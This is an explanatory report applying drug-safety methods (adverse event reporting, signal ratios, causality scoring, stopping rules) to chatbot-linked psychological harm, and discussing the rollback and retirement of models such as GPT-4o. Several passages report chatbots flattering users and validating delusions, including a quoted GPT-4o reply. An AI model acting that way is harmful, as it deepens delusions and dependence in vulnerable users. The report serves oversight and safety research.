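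A new drug has usually been taken by only a few thousand people when it goes on sale. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 trial participants suffers liver failure, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among the first million patients. Trials also tend to exclude pregnant women, frail people and those with several illnesses, and many last only a few months. Chatbot companies can test on far more people, but they learn much less about each person's health. Even researchers running clinical trials of chatbots have often failed to look for harm. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a review in which only two chatbot trials explicitly monitored adverse events, though newer studies have begun to do so.

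### From a report to an action

Voluntary reporting schemes grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Individual doctors noticed the pattern in 1961, and in 1964 Britain started its Yellow Card scheme so that doctors could report suspected drug reactions to one place. Patients, carers and the public can now use it too.

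A valid report of a suspected drug reaction needs only an identifiable patient, a person reporting, a suspected product and a harmful event. The reporter has to suspect a link but doesn't have to prove it. Manufacturers must pass these reports to regulators, generally within 15 days for the most serious cases in the EU and the United States. Allan Brooks's messages to OpenAI's support team in 2025 would have met this standard, since he identified himself, the product and a severe psychological effect. Staff at a drug company would have had to log his messages as a possible adverse reaction, even if they doubted them.

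Regulators look for signals by reading the reports and comparing how many they receive about different products. A signal only starts an investigation, in which assessors remove duplicate reports, look for other explanations and check whether trials, health records or the drug's known effects on the body support a link between the drug and the harm. Regulators can act before they have final proof, by adding a warning, writing to doctors, restricting who may take the drug or taking it off the market.

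Many people never report side effects, so regulators also search for harm themselves, which is called active surveillance. In the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Sentinel system, insurers and health systems run the same query on their own records and return only summary results. These queries can compare people who took a drug with similar people who did not. Regulators can also require a manufacturer to run a safety study after approval.

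In the EU, a new drug comes with a risk management plan that lists the known risks, the suspected risks and the important gaps in knowledge, and describes how the company will study and reduce each of them. A plan for a chatbot update might list a regression in handling self-harm as a known risk and the effect on people with bipolar disorder as a gap. It would also commit the company to particular studies with dates. System cards already contain some of the material for the lists, but they seldom include commitments to dated studies.

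### How rofecoxib stayed on sale

The FDA gained some of its powers because of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The agency approved it in 1999. The following year, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

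Merck argued that the trial's result came from naproxen protecting the heart, rather than rofecoxib damaging it. The trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. But to explain the result, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents perhaps a quarter. The FDA and Merck did not add the heart findings to the drug's label until April 2002, and nobody completed a large trial designed to settle the question.

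Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004. A trial testing whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps had found that people taking it had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events as people on placebo. Researchers led by FDA scientist David Graham later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Voluntary reports were little help in linking the painkiller to heart attacks, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor whose patient had one had no particular reason to suspect the drug. Such reports work best when the harm is unusual, like thalidomide's limb defects. If a man believes that ChatGPT is conscious and has chosen him for a mission, his family will probably connect the belief with the chatbot. They are less likely to make that connection if he becomes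 depressed or gets divorced, so a company would need randomised comparisons to find an increase in those outcomes.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is a closer parallel to Merck's handling of conflicting evidence. The company relied on reassuring online experiments despite the regression in its offline self-harm tests. OpenAI may be right that ordinary users were unaffected, but Merck's explanation also seemed reasonable to many people in 2000, and no trial refuted it until 2004. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies, on a timetable, of drugs already on sale, and told it to build the surveillance system that became Sentinel.

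### Comparing reports about different models

A regulator with thousands of reports needs a quick way to find the combinations of product and harm that deserve a closer look. The usual method is to ask whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. Here are invented figures for a chatbot register:

| | Reports of dependence | Reports of other problems | All reports |
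| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other models | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds, meaning reports of dependence divided by reports of everything else:

ROR = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,900) ≈ 3.06

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) are close here because few of the reports are about dependence. In a register devoted to psychological harm, they could differ widely. If dependence made up 60% of the reports about one model and 20% of those about the others, the PRR would still be 3, but the ROR would be 6.

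A common rule treats a combination as worth investigating if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the product made no difference, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% significance level. In the example, chi-squared is about 29. For the ROR, regulators often require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 1. Here the interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.6, so the new model meets both criteria for investigation. A register that compares hundreds of models and harms will produce some false alarms by chance.

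Neither ratio shows that the new model is three times as likely to make someone dependent, because neither includes the number of users. If the new model had 10 million users and the others had 10 million in total, the register would have received 3 reports of dependence per million users of the new model and 10 per million users of the others. The new model would still have a PRR of 3, despite its lower rate of reports per user.

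Publicity can create a signal by itself. Suppose a lawsuit over dependence on the new model made its users three times as likely to report the problem. Without the lawsuit, 10 of 980 reports would have been about dependence instead of 30 of 1,000, almost the same share as for the other models. Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If an outage brought in 2,000 extra reports about the new model, only 30 of 3,000 would be about dependence and the PRR would fall to 1.0, although nobody had become less dependent.

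Under-reporting makes the counts unreliable even without these distortions. Studies of medicines suggest that around nine in ten adverse reactions never reach regulators. With chatbots, the doctor may not know there is anything to report. A Danish man in his twenties developed mania and delusions in 2025 while using ChatGPT intensively. He mentioned ChatGPT on arriving at hospital, but staff did not follow up. The connection emerged about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist.

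### Judging whether the chatbot caused it

To assess a single case, drug safety staff first check that the harm began after the person took the drug. They then look for other causes and ask whether the person recovered after stopping the drug (dechallenge) and whether the harm returned when the person took it again (rechallenge). If the harm returned and nothing else had changed, that is strong evidence that the drug caused it. Doctors don't normally restart a drug on purpose after a dangerous reaction, but patients sometimes take it again by accident.

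*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a patient at the University of California, San Francisco. She was 26, worked in medicine and had no history of psychosis or mania. After a long shift without sleep, she began using GPT-4o in ChatGPT and asked it to help find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She was in a psychiatric hospital a few hours later.

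She recovered within a week, went home and resumed using ChatGPT. Three months later the delusions returned. This sequence looks like a positive dechallenge followed by a positive rechallenge, but several other things changed at the same times.

| Possible influence | First episode | Recovery | Relapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Heavy use of GPT-4o | Apparently interrupted | Heavy use of GPT-5 |
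| Sleep | Very little | Medication available | Little, because of air travel |
| Prescribed stimulant | Taking it | Withheld | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Reduced | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |

Any of these changes could have contributed, and the case can't show which did. The rechallenge is also harder to interpret because it involved a new model. Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. That is some evidence against the chatbot being the main cause. But the logs from before her first admission show GPT-4o encouraging the belief as it formed, which supports the opposite conclusion.

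The Naranjo scale, a standard questionnaire for drug reactions, shows how much depends on the treatment of such overlaps. A lenient assessor could give this case 2 points because the illness followed the exposure, 1 for recovery, 2 for the relapse and 1 because hospital staff confirmed the symptoms, then subtract 1 for the alternative causes. The total of 5 would make the chatbot a "probable" cause. Without the 3 points for recovery and relapse, which have other good explanations, the total is 2, or "possible". The lower rating seems more reasonable.​

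The Danish man's case has fewer rival explanations. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs and generally slept about eight hours a night, though he was under stress from illness in his family. His psychiatrists believe that ChatGPT helped cause his symptoms. But he kept using it in hospital while those symptoms eased, so his recovery is not a clean dechallenge. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) attributes another man's mania to drugs, although a chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused delusions.

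Chatbot companies can use transcripts to run a test that drug assessors can't. A company could send Ms. A's last messages, with the conversation before them, to GPT-4o and other models, a hundred times each. If GPT-4o encouraged the delusion in 80 replies and another model did so in 5, the encouragement would be due to GPT-4o rather than chance. The test would endanger nobody, but it couldn't show whether Ms. A would have stayed well with the other model.

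### The cases collected so far

The September 2026 study *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* is the largest published series of individual accounts, with 185 usable reports. The Human Line Project, a support group, gathered them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The people affected submitted 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others submitted 90. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

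The reported consequences were often severe. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* counts 105 people who became isolated, 39 who were hospitalized and 31 who lost a job. Four reports described a death by suicide. In 50 of the 102 reports with clear delusions, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The raters worked from short, unverified accounts, and the first two raters agreed only 71% of the time on whether delusions were present, before a third stepped in.

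Relatives and other observers mentioned isolation in 84% of their reports, compared with 31% of first-hand reports, and loss of insight in 60%, compared with 22%. This may be because people fail to notice their own decline, or because families report only the worst cases. A scheme that accepted reports only from account holders would miss much of the isolation and loss of insight that observers describe.

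Most of the 86 people who dated the onset of harm placed it between April and September 2025. This period began with the withdrawn GPT-4o update and the wider use of memory across chats. The timing is a reason to investigate those changes, but it may also reflect ChatGPT's rapid growth and the opening of the reporting form in August 2025, when recent episodes were fresh in people's minds and the press was covering the subject. The researchers call their findings "preliminary signal detection".

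Other collections found cases in different ways. The New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted identified nearly 50 mental health crises. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviews 71 news articles about 36 cases. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search in Denmark.

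| Collection | How the cases came to light | Cases | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Line Project | People volunteered reports | 185 reports | 4 suicides |
| New York Times | Reporters looked for cases | Nearly 50 | 3 |
| Chung and colleagues | Newspapers had covered them | 36 | Suicide in 35 of 61 articles with usable data |
| Bergson and colleagues | Keyword search of records | 28 of 215,712 patients | Not given |
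| Aarhus University | Keyword search of records | 38 of about 54,000 patients | Not given |

The share of deaths varies so much because of how people found the cases. Editors are more likely to cover a suicide than a case in which a man believed a false theory of physics for three months and then recovered. Only one of the 61 articles cited police or medical documents. People who have died can't submit reports themselves, which lowers the share of deaths among volunteered reports. None of these shares is an estimate of how often a chatbot-related crisis is fatal.

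Unlike the other collections, the two hospital searches have known numbers of patients, so they can be used to calculate rates. The rate was 0.013% of patients at Vanderbilt and 0.07% in Denmark, but the Danish team counted every kind of psychological harm. Only 11 of its 38 cases mainly involved delusions, or 0.02% of patients, which is much closer to the Vanderbilt rate. Both hospital rates are probably too low because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The Danish team also found 32 patients whose chatbot use might have helped them.

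The similarity Bergson and colleagues report between their rate and OpenAI's estimates for possible signs of psychosis or mania means little. Their rate is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates are shares of users in a week and of messages. Their classification of the cases is more useful. They judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had brought on new symptoms in only 3, who had previously been healthy. In 6 others, AI had become the subject of the delusion.

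They also found that 24 of the 28 interactions (86%) came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a span covering about 57% of the study period. The excess is consistent with GPT-4o being unusually harmful, but it could also reflect wider chatbot use and more clinicians knowing to record it. News coverage can spread that awareness quickly. In January 2026, the New York Times published the mostly negative experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026).

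Together, these cases would count as a signal in drug safety, and a regulator would be right to demand an investigation. They come from several countries and kinds of source, and some include logs in which the chatbot plainly encouraged a delusion. They can't show how many people chatbots have made ill, or whether a particular update increased the number.

### Where chatbots differ from drugs

A rofecoxib tablet sold in 2003 was the same as one sold in 1999, whereas a chatbot's default model may change several times a year. If a register received 30 reports of a particular harm each year and the company replaced the model every ten weeks, each version would have about six reports, and the company would have replaced it before anyone had investigated them.

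Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem with vaccines and other biological medicines, which can vary between batches, so they ask for the batch number. The chatbot equivalent is the model version, but most users don't know it. The Human Line Project's form for relatives asks which platform the person used and when the harm happened, but not which model. A company could work out the version from the account and the dates, and group related versions to get larger samples.

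Chatbots also have no fixed dose. Someone can send three messages or talk all night, and memory and personality settings change what an hour of use involves. Respondents to the report form described very intensive use in 42 of the 185 cases, meaning use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions that ran overnight or lasted at least eight hours. More harm at higher doses is good evidence that a drug causes the harm, particularly when a trial assigns the dose. But heavy chatbot use can also be a symptom, since a person who is becoming manic may sleep less and chat more.

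A chatbot company has transcripts of what its product said, whereas a drug company never has a record of everything a pill did. This is a great advantage, but the hospital has the diagnosis, and neither the chatbot company nor the hospital can assess a case properly alone. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a project with Stanford that aims to connect the two kinds of evidence, using patients' chat logs and treatment records. Sentinel's method could help do this on a larger scale. With patients' consent, a trusted body could match a hospital's cases to model versions and return only totals.

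Drug companies also hold most of the early evidence about their products, as Merck did, but unlike chatbot companies, they are legally required to hand much of it over. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that chatbot companies share anonymised adverse event data with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which no harm followed. Records of harmful cases alone can't show how often the same warning signs appear without harm following. For example, even if 90% of people who were later admitted to hospital had chatted through the night, researchers would need to know how many other users did the same before treating it as a warning sign.

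### A Yellow Card for chatbots

Several researchers want a public reporting scheme. Dohnány and colleagues propose a central platform, modelled on the Yellow Card, where users, teachers and therapists could report new kinds of harm. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) suggest adapting the Yellow Card itself. Clinicians would ask patients about their chatbot use and report cases, researchers and developers would look for the cause, and regulators would check that the company had fixed it.

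The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the Yellow Card scheme, already takes reports about medical software. It told Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, that it strongly encourages doctors to report suspected inaccuracies in AI tools. But ChatGPT falls outside the rules for medical devices, so OpenAI doesn't have a device manufacturer's duty to respond to these reports.

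People also have to know that the scheme exists. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025) interviewed 200 people for the MHRA about apps that support mental health, as reported in *Digital Mental Health Technology*. Few users had heard of the Yellow Card, although 59 of the 131 adults in the focus groups had had a bad reaction to a medicine or medical device. No participant thought of it unprompted as the place to report harm from an app. Many said they would stop using a bad app, or would blame their own condition. One called the scheme "a black box" because it was unclear what happened after a report. The participants mostly used wellness apps, and users of a general chatbot seem even less likely to think of reporting harm to a drug regulator.

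Existing registers of AI incidents have the same problem. Reiter (2026) points out in *AI in Healthcare* that governments don't require anyone to report chatbot incidents to them, so coverage is very uneven. Registers that rely on the news can also record a study as if it were an event. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) logs the Danish records search as an incident. Its AI-generated summary includes the figure of 54,000 patients and the claim that the study found chatbots can worsen symptoms, but omits that only 38 patients had notes suggesting harm and that such notes can't prove the cause.

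Participants in the MHRA research wanted to report problems inside the app, through the same channel as ordinary feedback. That would suit chatbots. A button could attach the model version and date automatically, and the user could choose to include the conversation. The company should have to send copies of serious reports to an independent body, because the company has an interest in treating these reports as customer complaints. Relatives and doctors would need a separate website, because they can't use the patient's account and the patient may not believe anything is wrong.

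A similar reporting scheme for chatbots would be good at revealing kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for. The reports would be a poor basis for deciding whether a new model is worse than the old one, but a regulator could use a cluster of them to demand a proper comparison.

### What the law now requires

The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include those that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act provides for fines from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice allows 10 days for a first report of a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. OpenAI,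 Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined.

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide the models behind commercial chatbots, including a duty to report serious incidents. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, which calls for a public register of adverse events, overlooks these duties when it says the Act leaves commercial chatbots unregulated. But the reporting duty is much narrower than in drug safety monitoring. A drug company has to report a suspected reaction, whereas the AI Act refers to an incident that "leads to" harm and does not say how strong the evidence of that link must be for a general-purpose model. A company could argue that a user's suicide had other causes and that it had nothing to report. Slow harms such as isolation would seldom qualify, and the Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports.

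California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. That description could fit ChatGPT as well as Character.AI, though a company might dispute it. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. People injured by a violation can sue.

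The annual report has to describe the operator's protocols and state how many times the chatbot referred users to crisis services. The number of referrals doesn't measure harm, because it could rise from 1 million to 1.5 million if the chatbot upset more people, recognised more of those already in danger, or gained users. The count also leaves out deaths, delusions and emotional reliance. California could make the figure more informative by asking for referrals per million users for each model version and an estimate of how many users in danger received no referral.

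## Patching, rolling back and retiring a model

When a company finds that a released model is harming users, it can correct the model's behaviour, restrict who uses it or withdraw it. The quickest corrections often fix only part of the problem, and withdrawing the model can hurt people who depend on it.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | Time needed | Whom it reaches | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
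| Change the system prompt | Hours | Everyone who uses the company's app | The underlying tendency remains |
| Send sensitive conversations to another model | Hours, if the company already has a routing system | People whose conversations the detector recognises | The chatbot's personality changes abruptly |
| Add break reminders or time limits | Days | Heavy users | People dismiss the reminders or switch to another chatbot |
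| Set an age limit | Weeks | People the company identifies as minors | Minors lose a companion or evade the limit |
| Roll back | About a day | Everyone who uses the model | The old version's faults return |
| Retrain | Weeks | Everyone who uses the model | New faults appear |
| Retire | None, or a notice period | Everyone who still uses the model | Attached users lose it |

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its system prompt within hours of deciding to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update, then took about a day to roll the update back. In October 2025, it released a safer default model, seven weeks after the version that model replaced. The other times in the table are rough estimates.

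A company can combine these corrections, for example by changing the prompt the same evening, rolling back the next day and retraining over the following weeks. Even a prompt change needs a quick test, because an instruction not to flatter users could also make the model colder towards someone in distress.

Routing suits harms that a detector can recognise. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. Routing would have done little about the April flattery, because it turned up in answers to ordinary requests.

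OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, but it does not appear to have published evidence that users stop when they see them. A time limit is harder to ignore, but it restricts a novelist drafting dialogue as much as someone who has not slept for three days, unless the company applies it only to users who show signs of trouble.

### Checking the version to restore

A rollback helps only if the earlier version was better. Suppose OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 because 9.9% of its replies in simulated conversations about self-harm violated policy. Restoring the June version of the previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, would have cut that rate to 3.3%, but restoring the May version would have raised it to 14.8%.

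The company has to run its current tests on the old model, since some of them may not have existed when that model was released. It should test the whole app as well as the model. Filters and system prompts that developers adjusted for the new model may not suit the old one, and the old model may read memories that the new one saved. If the new model had saved a note that a user was "chosen for a mission", the old model could continue to reinforce the delusion. The company should run these checks before it launches the new model, and keep the old one ready to run.

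None of these corrections fully works once a company has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own hardware, according to VentureBeat. The company can publish a safer version, but it can't delete other people's copies or change the system prompts they use. People can also make a downloaded model more harmful. Kirk and colleagues made Meta's Llama more relationship-seeking by adjusting its internal activity, and a developer of companion apps could do the same. A company should therefore demand stronger evidence of safety before releasing weights than before updating its own app.

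### A stopping rule written before launch

A stopping rule commits a company, before launch, to withdrawing or restricting a model if it sees a particular result. Suppose a company gives an update to 10% of its 1.2 billion weekly users and leaves the rest on the old model. Its rule might be:

- **Measure:** Each week, reviewers who don't know which model wrote the replies check the conversations of 5,000 randomly chosen users of each model who show signs of suicidal planning. They count the users who received a seriously bad reply.
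- **Threshold:** The count for the new model is at least 25 higher than the count for the old one, a difference of 0.5 percentage points.
- **Authority:** The safety officer on duty orders the rollback. The head of product can appeal to the chief executive, but the rollback goes ahead in the meantime.
- **Time allowed:** The company sends conversations about suicide to the old model within 4 hours and moves all users back to it within 48 hours.
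- **Version to restore:** The exact version that the other 90% are using, which passed the current tests in the month before launch.

If the old model replies badly to 1% of these users, reviewers will find about 50 cases a week. An equally good new model would cross the threshold by chance in less than 1% of weeks, while one that replied badly to 2% would cross it in about 98% of weeks. A model that replied badly to 1.2% would cross it in only about one week in twelve, so the company should also add up the results over several weeks to detect small increases.

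Now suppose the reviewers find 52 cases for the old model and 83 for the new one in the second week. The difference of 31, or 0.62 percentage points, triggers the rule. About 180,000 of the new model's users show signs of suicidal planning each week, so the update is giving a seriously bad reply to roughly 1,100 more of them a week, or about 160 a day. If the company had already released the update to everyone, each day spent debating the result would affect about 1,600 people.

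At five minutes per user, the checks would require about 21 full-time reviewers, not counting time spent discarding false alarms. That is a modest expense for a company with over a billion users. A smaller company would have fewer cases to check and would need a higher threshold or a longer period.

Acting early also makes withdrawal less painful, because few users will have grown attached to a model after two weeks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it.

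### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users had no transition period, and many protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. One told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Within 24 hours, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for people on the $20-a-month Plus plan, but not for those on the free plan. Altman wrote that removing older models so suddenly "was a mistake". In the same post, he warned that a small percentage of users could suffer if the chatbot reinforced their delusions or undermined their long-term well-being.

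Users who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get replies from it, because from September the routing system could send emotional conversations to a different model. This protected some users from GPT-4o's worst replies, but it felt like another removal to those who wanted GPT-4o for exactly these conversations. Wu found that in 21% of the #keep4o posts with a specific demand, users opposed such interventions in the model's behavior.

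On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The announcement did not give safety as a reason. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating, but offered no counselling or other help for people in distress.

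Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated that GPT-4o had about 100,000 daily users by taking 0.1% of an estimated 100 million daily ChatGPT users. That is probably too low, since ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month. If a third of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would be about 300,000 people. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could select it, because the total includes free users, who could not.

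Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o using the API, where OpenAI continued to offer it. But Wu reports that on February 17 the company removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the most recent. Other users asked OpenAI to preserve the model permanently or release its weights. Releasing the weights would have made it impossible to withdraw GPT-4o from anyone.

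People who moved from GPT-4o to another model could soon lose that one too. OpenAI had said that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1, but *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 26 days after GPT-4o. By contrast, OpenAI lets organisations keep selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI could offer individuals a similar period.

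### How withdrawal affects users

Users protested partly out of grief and partly because they had lost the choice of which model to use. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the days after the August removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to appeal to users' rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users felt this way.

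Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts with a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. About 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement. The figures for demands are provisional because a language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked its reliability only on users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o.

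These studies describe what people said about losing a model. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such losses make users more distressed by comparing Reddit posts before and after 19 changes to companion apps and chatbots. The data contained about 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Automated classifiers estimated how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends.

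Immediately after a change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by an average of 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by an average of 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, the share would rise to about 1.1%. The 95% interval for the change in the odds of suicidal thoughts runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise, so the average effect on them is uncertain.

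The kind of change seems to matter more. Removing something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, was associated with a further 46% rise in the odds of expressing suicidal thoughts (interval 10% to 91%). When users lacked practical help, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model, or mental health resources, the odds of expressing loneliness were a further 49% higher (7% to 108%). Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, though 19 changes are too few to rule one out. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss.

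This is reasonable evidence that withdrawal can distress attached users, but it measures posts rather than people, and a change may prompt upset users to post more and contented ones to post less. A classifier could also mislabel mourning as suicidal thinking, for example when someone writes that they can't live without their companion. The researchers mostly selected changes that had provoked a visible backlash, so the average chatbot change is probably less upsetting than these.

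The distress can last for weeks. In February 2023 Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play without warning. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes research that found a higher share of negative Reddit posts for close to a month afterward. Users who felt that their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the Replika change produced stronger signs of loss than the switch to GPT-5. The paper also reports that after both changes, signs of poor mental health were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. Those users may have been less well beforehand, so the comparison can't show how much of their poor mental health the withdrawal caused.

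### Restrictions at other companies

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit in stages, according to Fortune (2025). It also promised a new age-checking system and other ways for teenagers to use its characters, such as making videos and stories. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to pressure from lawmakers and lawsuits over harm to children. One suit followed the suicide of a 14-year-old who had talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months.

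*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban "a much-needed intervention", but notes that several users described it as "absolute hell". The teenagers had nearly four weeks' notice and a gradual reduction in use, which is more than OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users in August. They could still use the characters in the video and story features, but these did not replace having a confidant.

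Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 but let them keep using its general assistant. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) reports that the pause came the week before a trial over Meta's alleged harms to children. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general were also investigating Meta and other makers of companion characters, and that New Mexico was suing Meta. The timing suggests that legal pressure influenced the decision, but it doesn't prove the motive.

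According to Do and colleagues' classification, the mental health chatbot Yara AI shut down because of its company's own safety concerns. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI do not appear to have reported withdrawing a released model over psychological harm in 2025 or 2026, although Anthropic has changed system prompts for this reason.

Neither Character.AI nor Meta appears to have published a measurement that triggered its restriction. If lawsuits prompt a restriction, people have already been hurt, and the company may have little time to prepare users. Do and colleagues found five cases in which companies narrowed what users could discuss or do with a chatbot, all for safety or compliance. None gave adequate notice, and only one offered practical help.

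### How quickly to withdraw a harmful model

Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that ending access to a chatbot can be essential, but becomes traumatic when the company doesn't help users through the transition. The users a company most wants to separate from a harmful model may also be most at risk if access ends suddenly. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress may be an expected response to losing a digital support service, but that the danger may be greater for someone with a delusional attachment. For example, a person who believes ChatGPT is a conscious partner could interpret its disappearance as murder.

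But every week of continued access exposes people to the harm that justified the withdrawal. In Transluce's simulations, GPT-4o and other models of its generation reinforced delusions or mania much more often than the newest models did. Suppose 300,000 people a week keep using an old model, and 210 of them (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania. If the old model reinforces delusions in 70% of these people and its replacement would do so in 20%, keeping the old model reinforces the delusions of 105 more people a week. The number would be higher if people who insist on keeping such a model are more vulnerable than average, as they may be.

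Attachment can also help to keep a harmful model in service. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement may lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon. Yet when OpenAI restored the model, Altman said the company would watch how many people used it to decide when to retire it, a standard that keeps a model in service longer when more people depend on it.

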